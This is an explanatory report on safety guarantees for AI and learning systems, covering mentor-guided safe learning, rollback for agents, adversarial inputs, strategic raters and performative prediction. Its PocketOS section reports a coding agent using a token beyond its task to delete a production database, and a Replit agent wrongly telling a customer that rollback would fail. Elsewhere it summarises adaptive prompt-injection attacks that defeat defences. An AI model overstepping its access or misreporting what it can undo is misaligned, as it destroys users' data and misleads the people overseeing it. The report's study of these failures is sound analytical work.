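In the first row, the average risk per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent as the run gets longer, so the agent is improving by the usual standard. But the expected number of catastrophes, if the agent could continue after each one, rises from 100 to 1,000. The total risk falls only if this average falls faster than 1/T.

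### Learning with a mentor

In both papers, the agent can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current state. The goal is to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking on a smaller and smaller share of steps. The agent never observes its payoffs. The reason given is that people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They therefore assume that the mentor follows one policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version of the theorem also requires some randomness in which state comes next, so that an adversary cannot pick each state exactly.

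The other main assumption is local generalisation, which says that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar state. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) the chance that action a is safe there. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. If a doctor says that a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray is harmless, the same answer is probably right for a spot of 3.1 millimetres. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 millimetres, the two spots are not really similar, and the description of the state has to reflect that. Without this assumption, the problem is impossible even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn.

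The 2025 paper adds the goal of earning reward. Its proof uses three reductions, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. The proof starts with an ordinary prediction algorithm that sees the mentor's answer at every step. If the mentor's policy is in the known class, this algorithm makes only about d × ln T wrong predictions in T steps, where d measures how complicated the class is.

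The first reduction makes this algorithm ask at random, an average of k times per run. It learns from only a fraction k/T of the answers, so it makes up to T/k times as many mistakes.

The second makes the agent cautious. Before acting, the agent looks for an earlier state, within a distance ε of the current one, in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it acts. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer, and stores it. A mistake can then add at most L × ε to the risk of catastrophe, because the mentor has approved the same action in a nearby state.

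The third paper leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that it also earns high reward. An agent can earn less than its mentor because it acts worse in the states it visits or because it ends up in worse states. Plaut and colleagues bound the two losses separately. For the second, they define catastrophe as reaching a state the mentor would probably not have reached. This works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. The total loss of reward is at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe.

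Together, these steps give the main theorem. An agent that starts without knowledge of its environment can approach its mentor's average reward while the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. The theorem covers environments with infinitely many states, where the agent may be unable to return to a state it has left. The paper describes it as the first such guarantee for infinitely many states.

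### What the guarantee costs

The price depends on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both the lost reward and the number of questions are bounded by a quantity that grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

If we leave out constants and the factor d × ln T, then for n = 1 and a million steps the agent asks roughly 32,000 times and makes about 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 × L to the risk, for a total of 0.032 × L. Multiplying by a million steps gives a loss of about 32,000 × L. The table shows how this loss grows with the number of dimensions.

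| Dimensions n | Bound for T = one million | As a share of T | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the agent may need the mentor on more than half of its first million steps. It then treats two states as similar if they are within a distance ε of about 0.28, but states that far apart are hardly similar if each feature ranges from 0 to 1. A real robot's camera image has thousands of dimensions, although fewer may matter for safety.

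The factor left out of the table also matters. For a million steps, ln T is about 14, so with n, L and d all equal to 1, including the factor raises the bound on added catastrophe risk from 3 percent to 44 percent, before any hidden constants. For ten dimensions, the bound exceeds 100 percent and gives no guarantee. These are worst-case upper bounds, so an actual agent could be far safer, but a certificate could not be based on that possibility.

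The bound is high mainly because examples have to cover an n-dimensional space, not because errors are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Daniil Ryabko's 2012 bound, for worlds with infinitely many states where every error is recoverable, has exactly the same exponent. They suggest that giving the agent a set of recorded examples before it starts could greatly reduce the bound. They also say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar each state is, which amounts to a perfect detector of unusual inputs that nobody has.

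In earlier work from 2019, Vanessa Kosoy proved a regret bound for an agent with a mentor in worlds with traps. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy's agent can eventually do better than its mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. They can show only that their own agent matches its mentor. But Kosoy's stronger result assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of possible worlds, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. Ten features that each take ten values already produce ten billion states.

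In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a more cautious agent, which judges each plan by the worst of the world models it still finds plausible and defers to a mentor when that worst case looks bad. Their work concentrates on safety, and Plaut and colleagues note that its reward guarantee compares performance only from the agent's present state onwards, so it would not by itself penalise an earlier fall into Hell.

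### Slow and mistaken mentors

All of these results assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. At one minute per question, the 32,000 questions in the one-dimensional case would take a mentor 13 working weeks of 40 hours, and the 534,000 in the ten-dimensional case would take more than four years. The agent also needs somewhere safe to wait. A program that asks before deleting a file can pause for a day with little harm, but a car can't safely pause in the middle of a junction, and neither can a controller for an unstable plant, where errors keep growing until the answer arrives. Such agents have to ask early enough to still be inside the recoverable set when the reply comes.

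The mentor's answers can also be wrong. Regret measures the agent against its mentor, so low regret implies safety only if the mentor is safe. A mentor whose decisions lead to a catastrophe once in 100,000 steps has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing a million steps without one. An agent that matched this mentor perfectly would have zero regret but would almost certainly cause a catastrophe over those million steps.

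The theorem allows a mentor with a bad policy but not one who makes occasional slips, because it assumes that the mentor always gives the same answer in the same state. A slip would do more harm here than in ordinary supervision because the agent stores the answer and treats it as approval for the same action in every nearby state. One wrong click could therefore make a dangerous action look familiar. Asking a second person when an answer differs from those in nearby states would catch some of these slips, but would require even more questions.

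### Undo for software agents

Unlike a car, a computer can often undo an action by restoring an earlier state exactly. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | leaves the world unchanged | reading a file |
| Reversible | another action restores the earlier state exactly | setting and unsetting a flag |
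| Compensable | another action makes the result acceptable, at a cost | cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | nothing repairs it at a reasonable cost | deleting the only copy of some data |

The name of the first class is misleading. Programmers normally call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and deleting a file meets that test. Actions in this class are harmless because they change nothing.

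Zhai and colleagues study users who change their minds while an agent is working. They show that if a new instruction conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the instruction conflicts with an irreversible action, no algorithm can fully carry it out. Both results follow directly from the definitions. In practice, a better model cannot unsend an email, so limiting these problems means changing the tools or postponing the irreversible steps.

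They also rate each task by the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. This share is a poor measure of danger because a task with 19 harmless tools and one tool that deletes databases would score 95 percent.

The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed in 1987, splits a long database transaction into steps and gives each step a compensating action. If a travel program has booked a flight and a hotel and then finds no rental car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller may still owe two cancellation fees, and a cancellation can fail.

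*POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026) describes STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS groups its repairs into short transactions, keeps a stack of executed actions, and measures the severity of the fault with a single number. If a transaction makes the number worse, an undo agent reverses the actions, starting with the latest. Under this rule, called transactional non-regression, no transaction should leave the service worse than it was before. For example, if an attempted repair raises severity from 5 to 7, the undo agent brings it back to 5, and the system can try something else. This works only if every action on the stack has an undo that restores the earlier state, and if the number reflects all the damage that matters. A repair that fixed the service by deleting customer records would pass if the number counted only failed requests.

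Other designers try to identify irreversible actions before they happen. Kang and colleagues built POLAR, which searches a hand-written list of inverse actions for a way to undo each proposed call. It scores the undo path by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.8. An exact inverse can score 1, a compensation that loses 30 percent of the value scores at most 0.7, and a message to outsiders scores 0.

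They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four smaller models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but the strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54, and one model's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so some of the refusals may have been justified. But customers often ask for actions that nobody can exactly reverse, and an agent that refuses all of them is not very useful.

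*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent keep working but delays the effects of its actions. It applies file changes to a shadow copy and holds messages, payments and other outward effects in an outbox. When the task is finished, it checks everything together, then either commits the changes and releases the outbox or discards both. This catches combinations of calls that look harmless individually, such as reading a log that contains a secret key, writing a summary that includes the key, and posting the summary to a chat channel. Of 45 workflows that ended in a policy violation when agents acted directly, versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time and *Cordon* stopped all 45. A typical rollback took about 4 milliseconds.

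Staging works best when the agent can continue without a response from the outside world. If an agent must know whether the airline accepted a booking before it chooses a hotel, it has to release the booking first. Once an effect has left the outbox, Chen and colleagues' system can only record it and try to compensate for it.

Rollback is rare in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27, or about 6 percent, offered any form of rollback, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. Some of the 27 only revert an entry in the agent's own memory. Others unwind a half-finished task or undo an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues say that undoing outside effects is the rarest kind. They describe their collection as a map of the field rather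 than a complete count, and it doesn't show how many commercial products have an undo function.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's entire production database, the one its customers were using, in about nine seconds.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of PocketOS, describes an agent that was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when a login credential failed to match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the deletion of production data. Railway's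 programming interface (API) required no confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups, so one call deleted both, and the newest copy PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

Customers arrived to collect cars the next morning, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

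Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the deleted data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting the founder. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The founder's first account was therefore right about the outage but overstated the data loss.

Abdelwahab gave Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. An API deletion also cascaded to the backups and made them appear unavailable, though Railway kept further copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster. Neither account makes clear which copy the engineers restored. Railway has since extended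 the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that some people blamed PocketOS itself for giving an agent access to critical systems.

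PocketOS had backups, but they were stored in the same place as the data they were meant to protect. A single cause could destroy both, as with Ariane 5's two inertial units, so the backups helped only against smaller accidents, such as a mistaken edit. The copies at another site were useful because the agent's token gave no access to them.

The case also shows that whether an action can be undone depends on how it is carried out. Deleting a volume was reversible through the website but, as far as the customer could tell, irreversible through the API. A certificate based on tests of the website would have been correct, but it would not have covered the API, which the agent used. A similar difference remains between deleting a volume and wiping it, which empties it but leaves it in place. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume removes all its backups. In May 2026, a user who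 had accidentally replaced a volume asked for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The reply said that the 48-hour grace period applied to deleted volumes, but not in the same way to wiped ones.

An agent's own judgement of whether it can undo an action is unreliable. After the deletion, Cursor's agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without a request. This account is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the cause, but it shows that the written rule did not prevent the deletion. In 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit made the opposite error. After deleting a customer's database, it said that a rollback would not work, but the customer recovered the data by hand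 (Fortune, 2025).

Human supervision during the act would not have helped either. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A delay before deletion becomes final gives people time to respond, and a deleted file does not get worse in the meantime, unlike an error in an unstable plant. But the delay protects only data that somebody misses within 48 hours, so a rarely used table could be permanently lost before anyone noticed. It also does not help customers who need the data immediately.

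Operators can check whether their undo is independent before they need it. They can use the agent's credentials on a full copy of the system to delete everything within reach, by every available route, and then try to restore the data from whatever is left.

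## Users, raters and inputs that are not honest

Undo functions and backups protect mainly against mistakes. Some people try to make a system fail, and a failure rate measured over ordinary users is a poor estimate of how often those attempts will succeed.

Suppose a system gives a harmful response to 0.1 percent of ordinary requests. Someone who sends 1,000 independent requests has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one such response, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.63. An adaptive adversary, who chooses each input based on earlier responses, does better. If only one of a million possible inputs caused a failure, but every response revealed which half of the remaining inputs contained it, 20 requests would be enough to find it. Real systems reveal much less, but any useful hint reduces the number of attempts needed.

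*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported near-zero success rates for most of the 12. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rose from 21.7 percent under fixed tests to 41.8 percent under adaptive ones, although the second figure comes from a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

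### Randomised smoothing

A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong label. Many defences against such changes worked in tests and then failed against stronger adversaries. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a proof instead. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

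R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can then change the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64.

The proof works because a change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap, so the classifier must still give many of the copies the same label. In the example, the worst possible change of size 0.3 reduces the label's probability from 0.9 to about 0.75, and the worst of size 0.64 reduces it to 0.5. The proof holds for any classifier, even if the adversary knows exactly how it works, but it assumes that the adversary makes only small changes.

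Cohen and colleagues also prove that the radius cannot be improved without further information, because for any larger change there is a classifier with the same probabilities whose label would change. To measure a change, they scale each colour value to run from 0 to 1, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. A change of size 1 can alter one value by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. Brightening a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by one level is a change of about 1.5, more than twice the radius in the example. The classifier would probably still give the right label, but the certificate does not cover this case.

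More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. The table gives the 2019 results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose label was correct and provably stayed the same within the radius.

| Radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
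| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

The method also needs many runs of the classifier for each image, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes. Even if the classifier gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the largest radius a developer can certify with 99.9 percent confidence at σ = 0.5 is about 1.2. With 100,000 copies, it is about 1.9.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) warns that a certificate for one type of change does not generally cover others. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that people who run influence operations paraphrase, crop images and put authentic material in a misleading context. Researchers can prove that a classifier withstands every substitution from a fixed list of synonyms, but that proof does not cover a genuine photograph with a false caption.

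Text also needs a different kind of noise because Gaussian noise is not well defined for words (*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, 2026). *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) derives a certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt. The certificate assumes that adversaries cannot see the random choices or adapt to the altered copies while the defence is running. It also assumes that changing at least k characters makes an attack fail with probability at least 1 − ε. ε depends on the attacks, so a value that is right for known attacks may be wrong for new ones.

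### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a range to a model's prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. In the simplest version, a developer measures the model's error on examples that were not used in training. To cover the true value 90 percent of the time with 99 such examples, the developer takes the 90th smallest error and allows that margin on either side of every new prediction.

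The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, which means reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The model does not have to be accurate, since a poor model gets wider ranges. But exchangeability fails if someone studies the model and then submits a case that it gets wrong.

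Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage is lost when exchangeability fails. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, which lies between 0 and 1. Let dᵢ be this distance between the original data sequence and the sequence with the new case and the i-th old case swapped. With n old cases and a permitted share of misses α,

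coverage ≥ 1 − α − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/(n + 1)

For exchangeable data every distance is zero, which gives back the original promise.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes a simpler bound for when all the old cases come from one distribution and the new case comes from another. Coverage then falls by at most the total variation distance between the two. If 5 percent of new users lie and the rest behave like the earlier ones, the distance is at most 0.05, so a guarantee of 90 percent coverage becomes a guarantee of at least 85 percent. This is an average over all users, so the range may still be wrong for every liar. If an adversary supplies all the inputs, the distance can be 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

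The loss is especially serious for certificates that promise very few failures. If a certificate permits a miss rate of 0.1 percent and 5 percent of participants lie, the actual rate could rise to 5.1 percent, about fifty times the permitted rate.

Coverage can fall well below its target even when no one is dishonest. Barber and colleagues set a target of 90 percent and measured 85.2 percent on Australian electricity data that changed over time. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, coverage was 89.9 percent. When they used American counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the 2020 presidential vote elsewhere, coverage was 74.3 percent.

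Their remedy gives more weight to old cases that are likely to resemble the new one. This raised coverage to about 89 percent on the electricity data and to between 82 and 84 percent on the election data. For data that change over time, the weight can fall by 1 percent for each step into the past. If the data changed abruptly k steps ago and have been steady since, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percent after 100 steps and 5 percent after 300. An adversary can change behaviour at any moment, and immediately after a change the bound on the loss is close to 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing about coverage.

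*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives bounds that are generally tighter because they use a different measure of distance. But a developer still has to know how far the new data are from the old, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* describes the total variation distance as impractical to estimate without knowing both distributions. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends conformal prediction to cases where people alter their inputs strategically. Part of its analysis covers alterations that approach a stable pattern, but an adaptive adversary has no reason to settle into one.

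### Strategic raters

Dishonesty can also enter during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Theorems about RLHF guarantee that, with enough data, the model's behaviour will approach the best available for the raters as a group. These theorems usually assume that raters report their preferences honestly.

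*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rater benefits from lying. Rater 1 cares only about one quality of a response, and rater 2 cares only about another. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 on the quality rater 1 cares about and 0 on the other.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
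| True value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Average if rater 1 claims to dislike the other quality | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The algorithm picks the response with the higher average, so it picks A when the reports are honest and B after the lie. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one published method, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the result almost worthless to the group, even with plenty of data and an excellent alternative available.

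A rule is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying. The paper shows that with k raters, any such rule achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or 10 percent with ten raters. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between two fixed options. For example, suppose each of ten raters has a favourite response worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following one rater gives an average benefit of 0.1, and the compromise gives 0.99.

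The loss on real preferences can be much smaller. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measured this loss for random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and does what that rater prefers. Raters cannot gain by lying, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is picked, and then an honest report gets them what they want. The majority margin in the table is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a choice, so 1 means complete agreement.

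| Preferences about | Majority margin | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Charitable food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss has no upper limit in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The measured figures also assume that a weighted sum of known features describes each person's preferences.

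Ordinary RLHF may be less vulnerable than the two-rater example suggests. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF is strategyproof if raters are perfectly consistent and the training questions match the ones the model receives in use. Each comparison then shows only which response a rater prefers, so exaggeration has no effect. But real raters sometimes answer the same question differently, and how often they do so indicates how strongly they prefer one response. A strategic rater can misrepresent that strength.

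Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a fix that sacrifices less performance than full strategyproofness. Their algorithm estimates each rater's preferences separately and uses the median weight for each quality, with an allowance for uncertainty. If five raters report weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, changing the 10 to 1,000 raises the mean from 4 to 202 but leaves the median at 3. The possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the number of ratings grows, and with many raters the result approaches the best possible.

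This requires a lot of data. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many ratings to keep the same bound on estimation error, or eight times as many in total. The theorem also assumes that the model can vary each quality of a response independently, but a response cannot be both very short and very thorough.

Developers can also use payment schemes that encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check the answers directly, such as those described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). But contracts and test questions are not feasible when the raters are anonymous users, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025).

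Removing the incentive to lie does not help if raters have no real preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that raters often have none on questions about values. When they excluded the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

Some certificates state exactly how much dishonesty they allow. Databases often keep copies of their data on several servers, which must agree even if some send false messages. In 1982, Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared this problem to one faced by Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors. Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees agreement among the honest servers as long as fewer than a third of all servers are faulty or dishonest.

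The limit comes from counting replies. Suppose f of n servers are dishonest and may send false replies or none at all. An honest server then cannot wait for more than n − f replies. But the missing replies may belong to honest servers that are slow, in which case f of the replies that did arrive are false. The remaining n − 2f honest replies must outnumber the false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. A group of four servers can tolerate one dishonest member, and a group of ten can tolerate three. Voting among an aircraft's control channels needs only 2f + 1 channels to tolerate f faulty ones if a reliable component receives every output on time.

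An operator can compare this limit with evidence about the servers. If each of ten servers has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that four or more are compromised is about 2 in a million. Identical software would undermine that independence, as it did for Ariane 5's inertial units. The guarantee disappears entirely with the fourth compromised server, but the operator knows this in advance. Developers could state a similar limit for conformal prediction by promising at least 85 percent coverage as long as no more than 5 percent of users lie.

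### Making the users more honest

Operators can also change who uses a system and how. Identity checks discourage abuse by making people accountable, rate limits cap the number of attempts, and monitoring lets operators exclude people who misuse the system. If each attempt at misuse has a 0.1 percent chance of success, limiting a person to ten attempts instead of a thousand reduces the chance of at least one success from 63 percent to 1 percent. Monitoring can achieve about the same without a limit. If it has a 10 percent chance of detecting each unsuccessful attempt, and the operator closes the account upon detection, a person has only about a 1 percent chance of succeeding first.

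These figures apply to a single account. With a limit of ten attempts each, 100 accounts provide 1,000 attempts, and the chance of a failure is back to 63 percent. Among a million users, 100 dishonest accounts are only one in 10,000. Rate limits therefore rely on identity checks that stop one person from opening many accounts. Byzantine fault tolerance has the same weakness, because it counts servers and not the people who control them. Rate limits also cannot count attempts on another copy of the system, such as a model that anyone can download. Once one person has found a failure, others may be able to repeat it.

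Monitoring relies on dishonest use looking different from ordinary use. An adaptive adversary can learn which behaviour gets an account closed and avoid it, so a detection rate measured on past cases may be too optimistic, as fixed tests of other defences are. Closing an account does not undo harm already done, so monitoring works best where a single failure is minor or reversible.

These measures are most reliable in closed settings. A hospital that accepts data only from its own staff knows who they are and can discipline them, while the operator of a public chatbot may have only a user's email address. Even when the user is verified and honest, a system can receive dishonest input from other people. He et al. study agents that work for a trusted user but read web pages, emails and database records that outsiders may have written.

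## Predictions that change what they predict

Even honest users can invalidate a certificate by acting on a system's predictions. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. Traffic forecasts have the opposite effect, because drivers fill up a road that an app predicts will be clear. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict.

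Developers can learn little about this problem from a model's accuracy on past data, because people produced those data in response to an earlier model or to none. Developers usually deal with the problem by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit a new model to those data, and repeat. Whether this process converges depends on how strongly people react to each model.

### When retraining settles down

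Let θ be the list of numbers that defines a model, and D(θ) the distribution of the data once people have reacted to it. The distribution sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit:

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the average distance data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The other two quantities describe the loss ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly model θ fits data point z. Strong convexity means that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a minimum curvature γ:

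ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′) · (θ − θ′) + (γ/2) × ‖θ − θ′‖²

The symbol ∇ℓ stands for the slope of the loss as the model changes. A bowl of this kind has a single lowest point, and the slope at distance d from it is at least γd. Smoothness limits how much the slope can depend on the data. If a data point moves by one unit, the slope changes by at most β:

‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β × ‖z − z′‖

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

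The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ, with the models G(θ) and G(φ) that retraining produces from them. Since G(φ) is the best fit to the data that φ produces, the average slope of the loss there is zero. Replacing those data with the data that θ produces shifts them by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope at G(φ) can rise to at most βε‖θ − φ‖. But strong convexity makes this slope at least γ times the distance from G(φ) to the new lowest point, G(θ). Together, the two limits give

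‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) × ‖θ − φ‖

If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and repeating it brings them all to the same point.

To illustrate the threshold, suppose a model predicts one number, θ, and the real average then becomes 1 + eθ. With the loss ½(z − θ)², both γ and β equal 1, so retraining converges if e is between −1 and 1. The first estimate is zero, and each new one is 1 plus e times the last.

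| e | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.94 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 6.51 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 6.11 | 15.9 | 1,164 | never |
| −1.1 | 1.24 | −0.76 | −55.4 | never |

The first three rows follow the same sum as accumulating errors, so short tests are again unreliable near the threshold. The last row describes a self-defeating prediction, such as a traffic forecast that people overreact to. Each retraining then overshoots in the opposite direction from the last, and by a larger amount.

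At e = 0.9 the final estimate of 10 is right, because the real average is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Without the feedback, the average would have been 1. A certificate of accuracy issued at this point would be correct, although the model's own predictions would have caused nine tenths of the average.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining never settles on some problems if the sensitivity reaches γ/β, or if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex. A neural network's loss is usually not strongly convex in its parameters, so Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, require strong convexity only in the network's predictions. But this requires a stricter limit on how the data change in response to the model, and the limit does not hold if a new model provokes behaviour that was impossible under the old one.

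### A stable outcome can be a bad one

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. Developers can check this by collecting data, retraining and comparing the two models. It is harder to tell whether a different model would have led to better outcomes, because the data contain only reactions to the current one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

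Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose half the coins each land heads with probability 0.6 + 0.3θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. For the other half, heads and tails are reversed. The table compares the stable model with the one with the lowest possible squared error.

| | Stable model | Model with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|
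| θ | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Predicted chance of heads | 64.3% | 75% |
| Actual chance of heads | 64.3% | 67.5% |
| Average squared error | 0.230 | 0.225 |

The second model is wrong about every coin, yet its error is lower because its predictions make the coins easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to the world as it is, from steering, which changes the world to make it easier to predict. A bank could likewise reduce its prediction error by making risky borrowers more certain to default. Low error after deployment is therefore not evidence that the people a model makes predictions about are better off.

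When people react weakly, the two models are at least close together. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the models differ by at most 2Lε/γ. This bound grows in proportion to the sensitivity ε, so the guarantee degrades gracefully.

### Guarantees for strong reactions

Many real reactions are too abrupt for the convergence theorem. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change a student's prospects. In an extreme version, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. If the model is repeatedly retrained on the latest data, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single model is stable.

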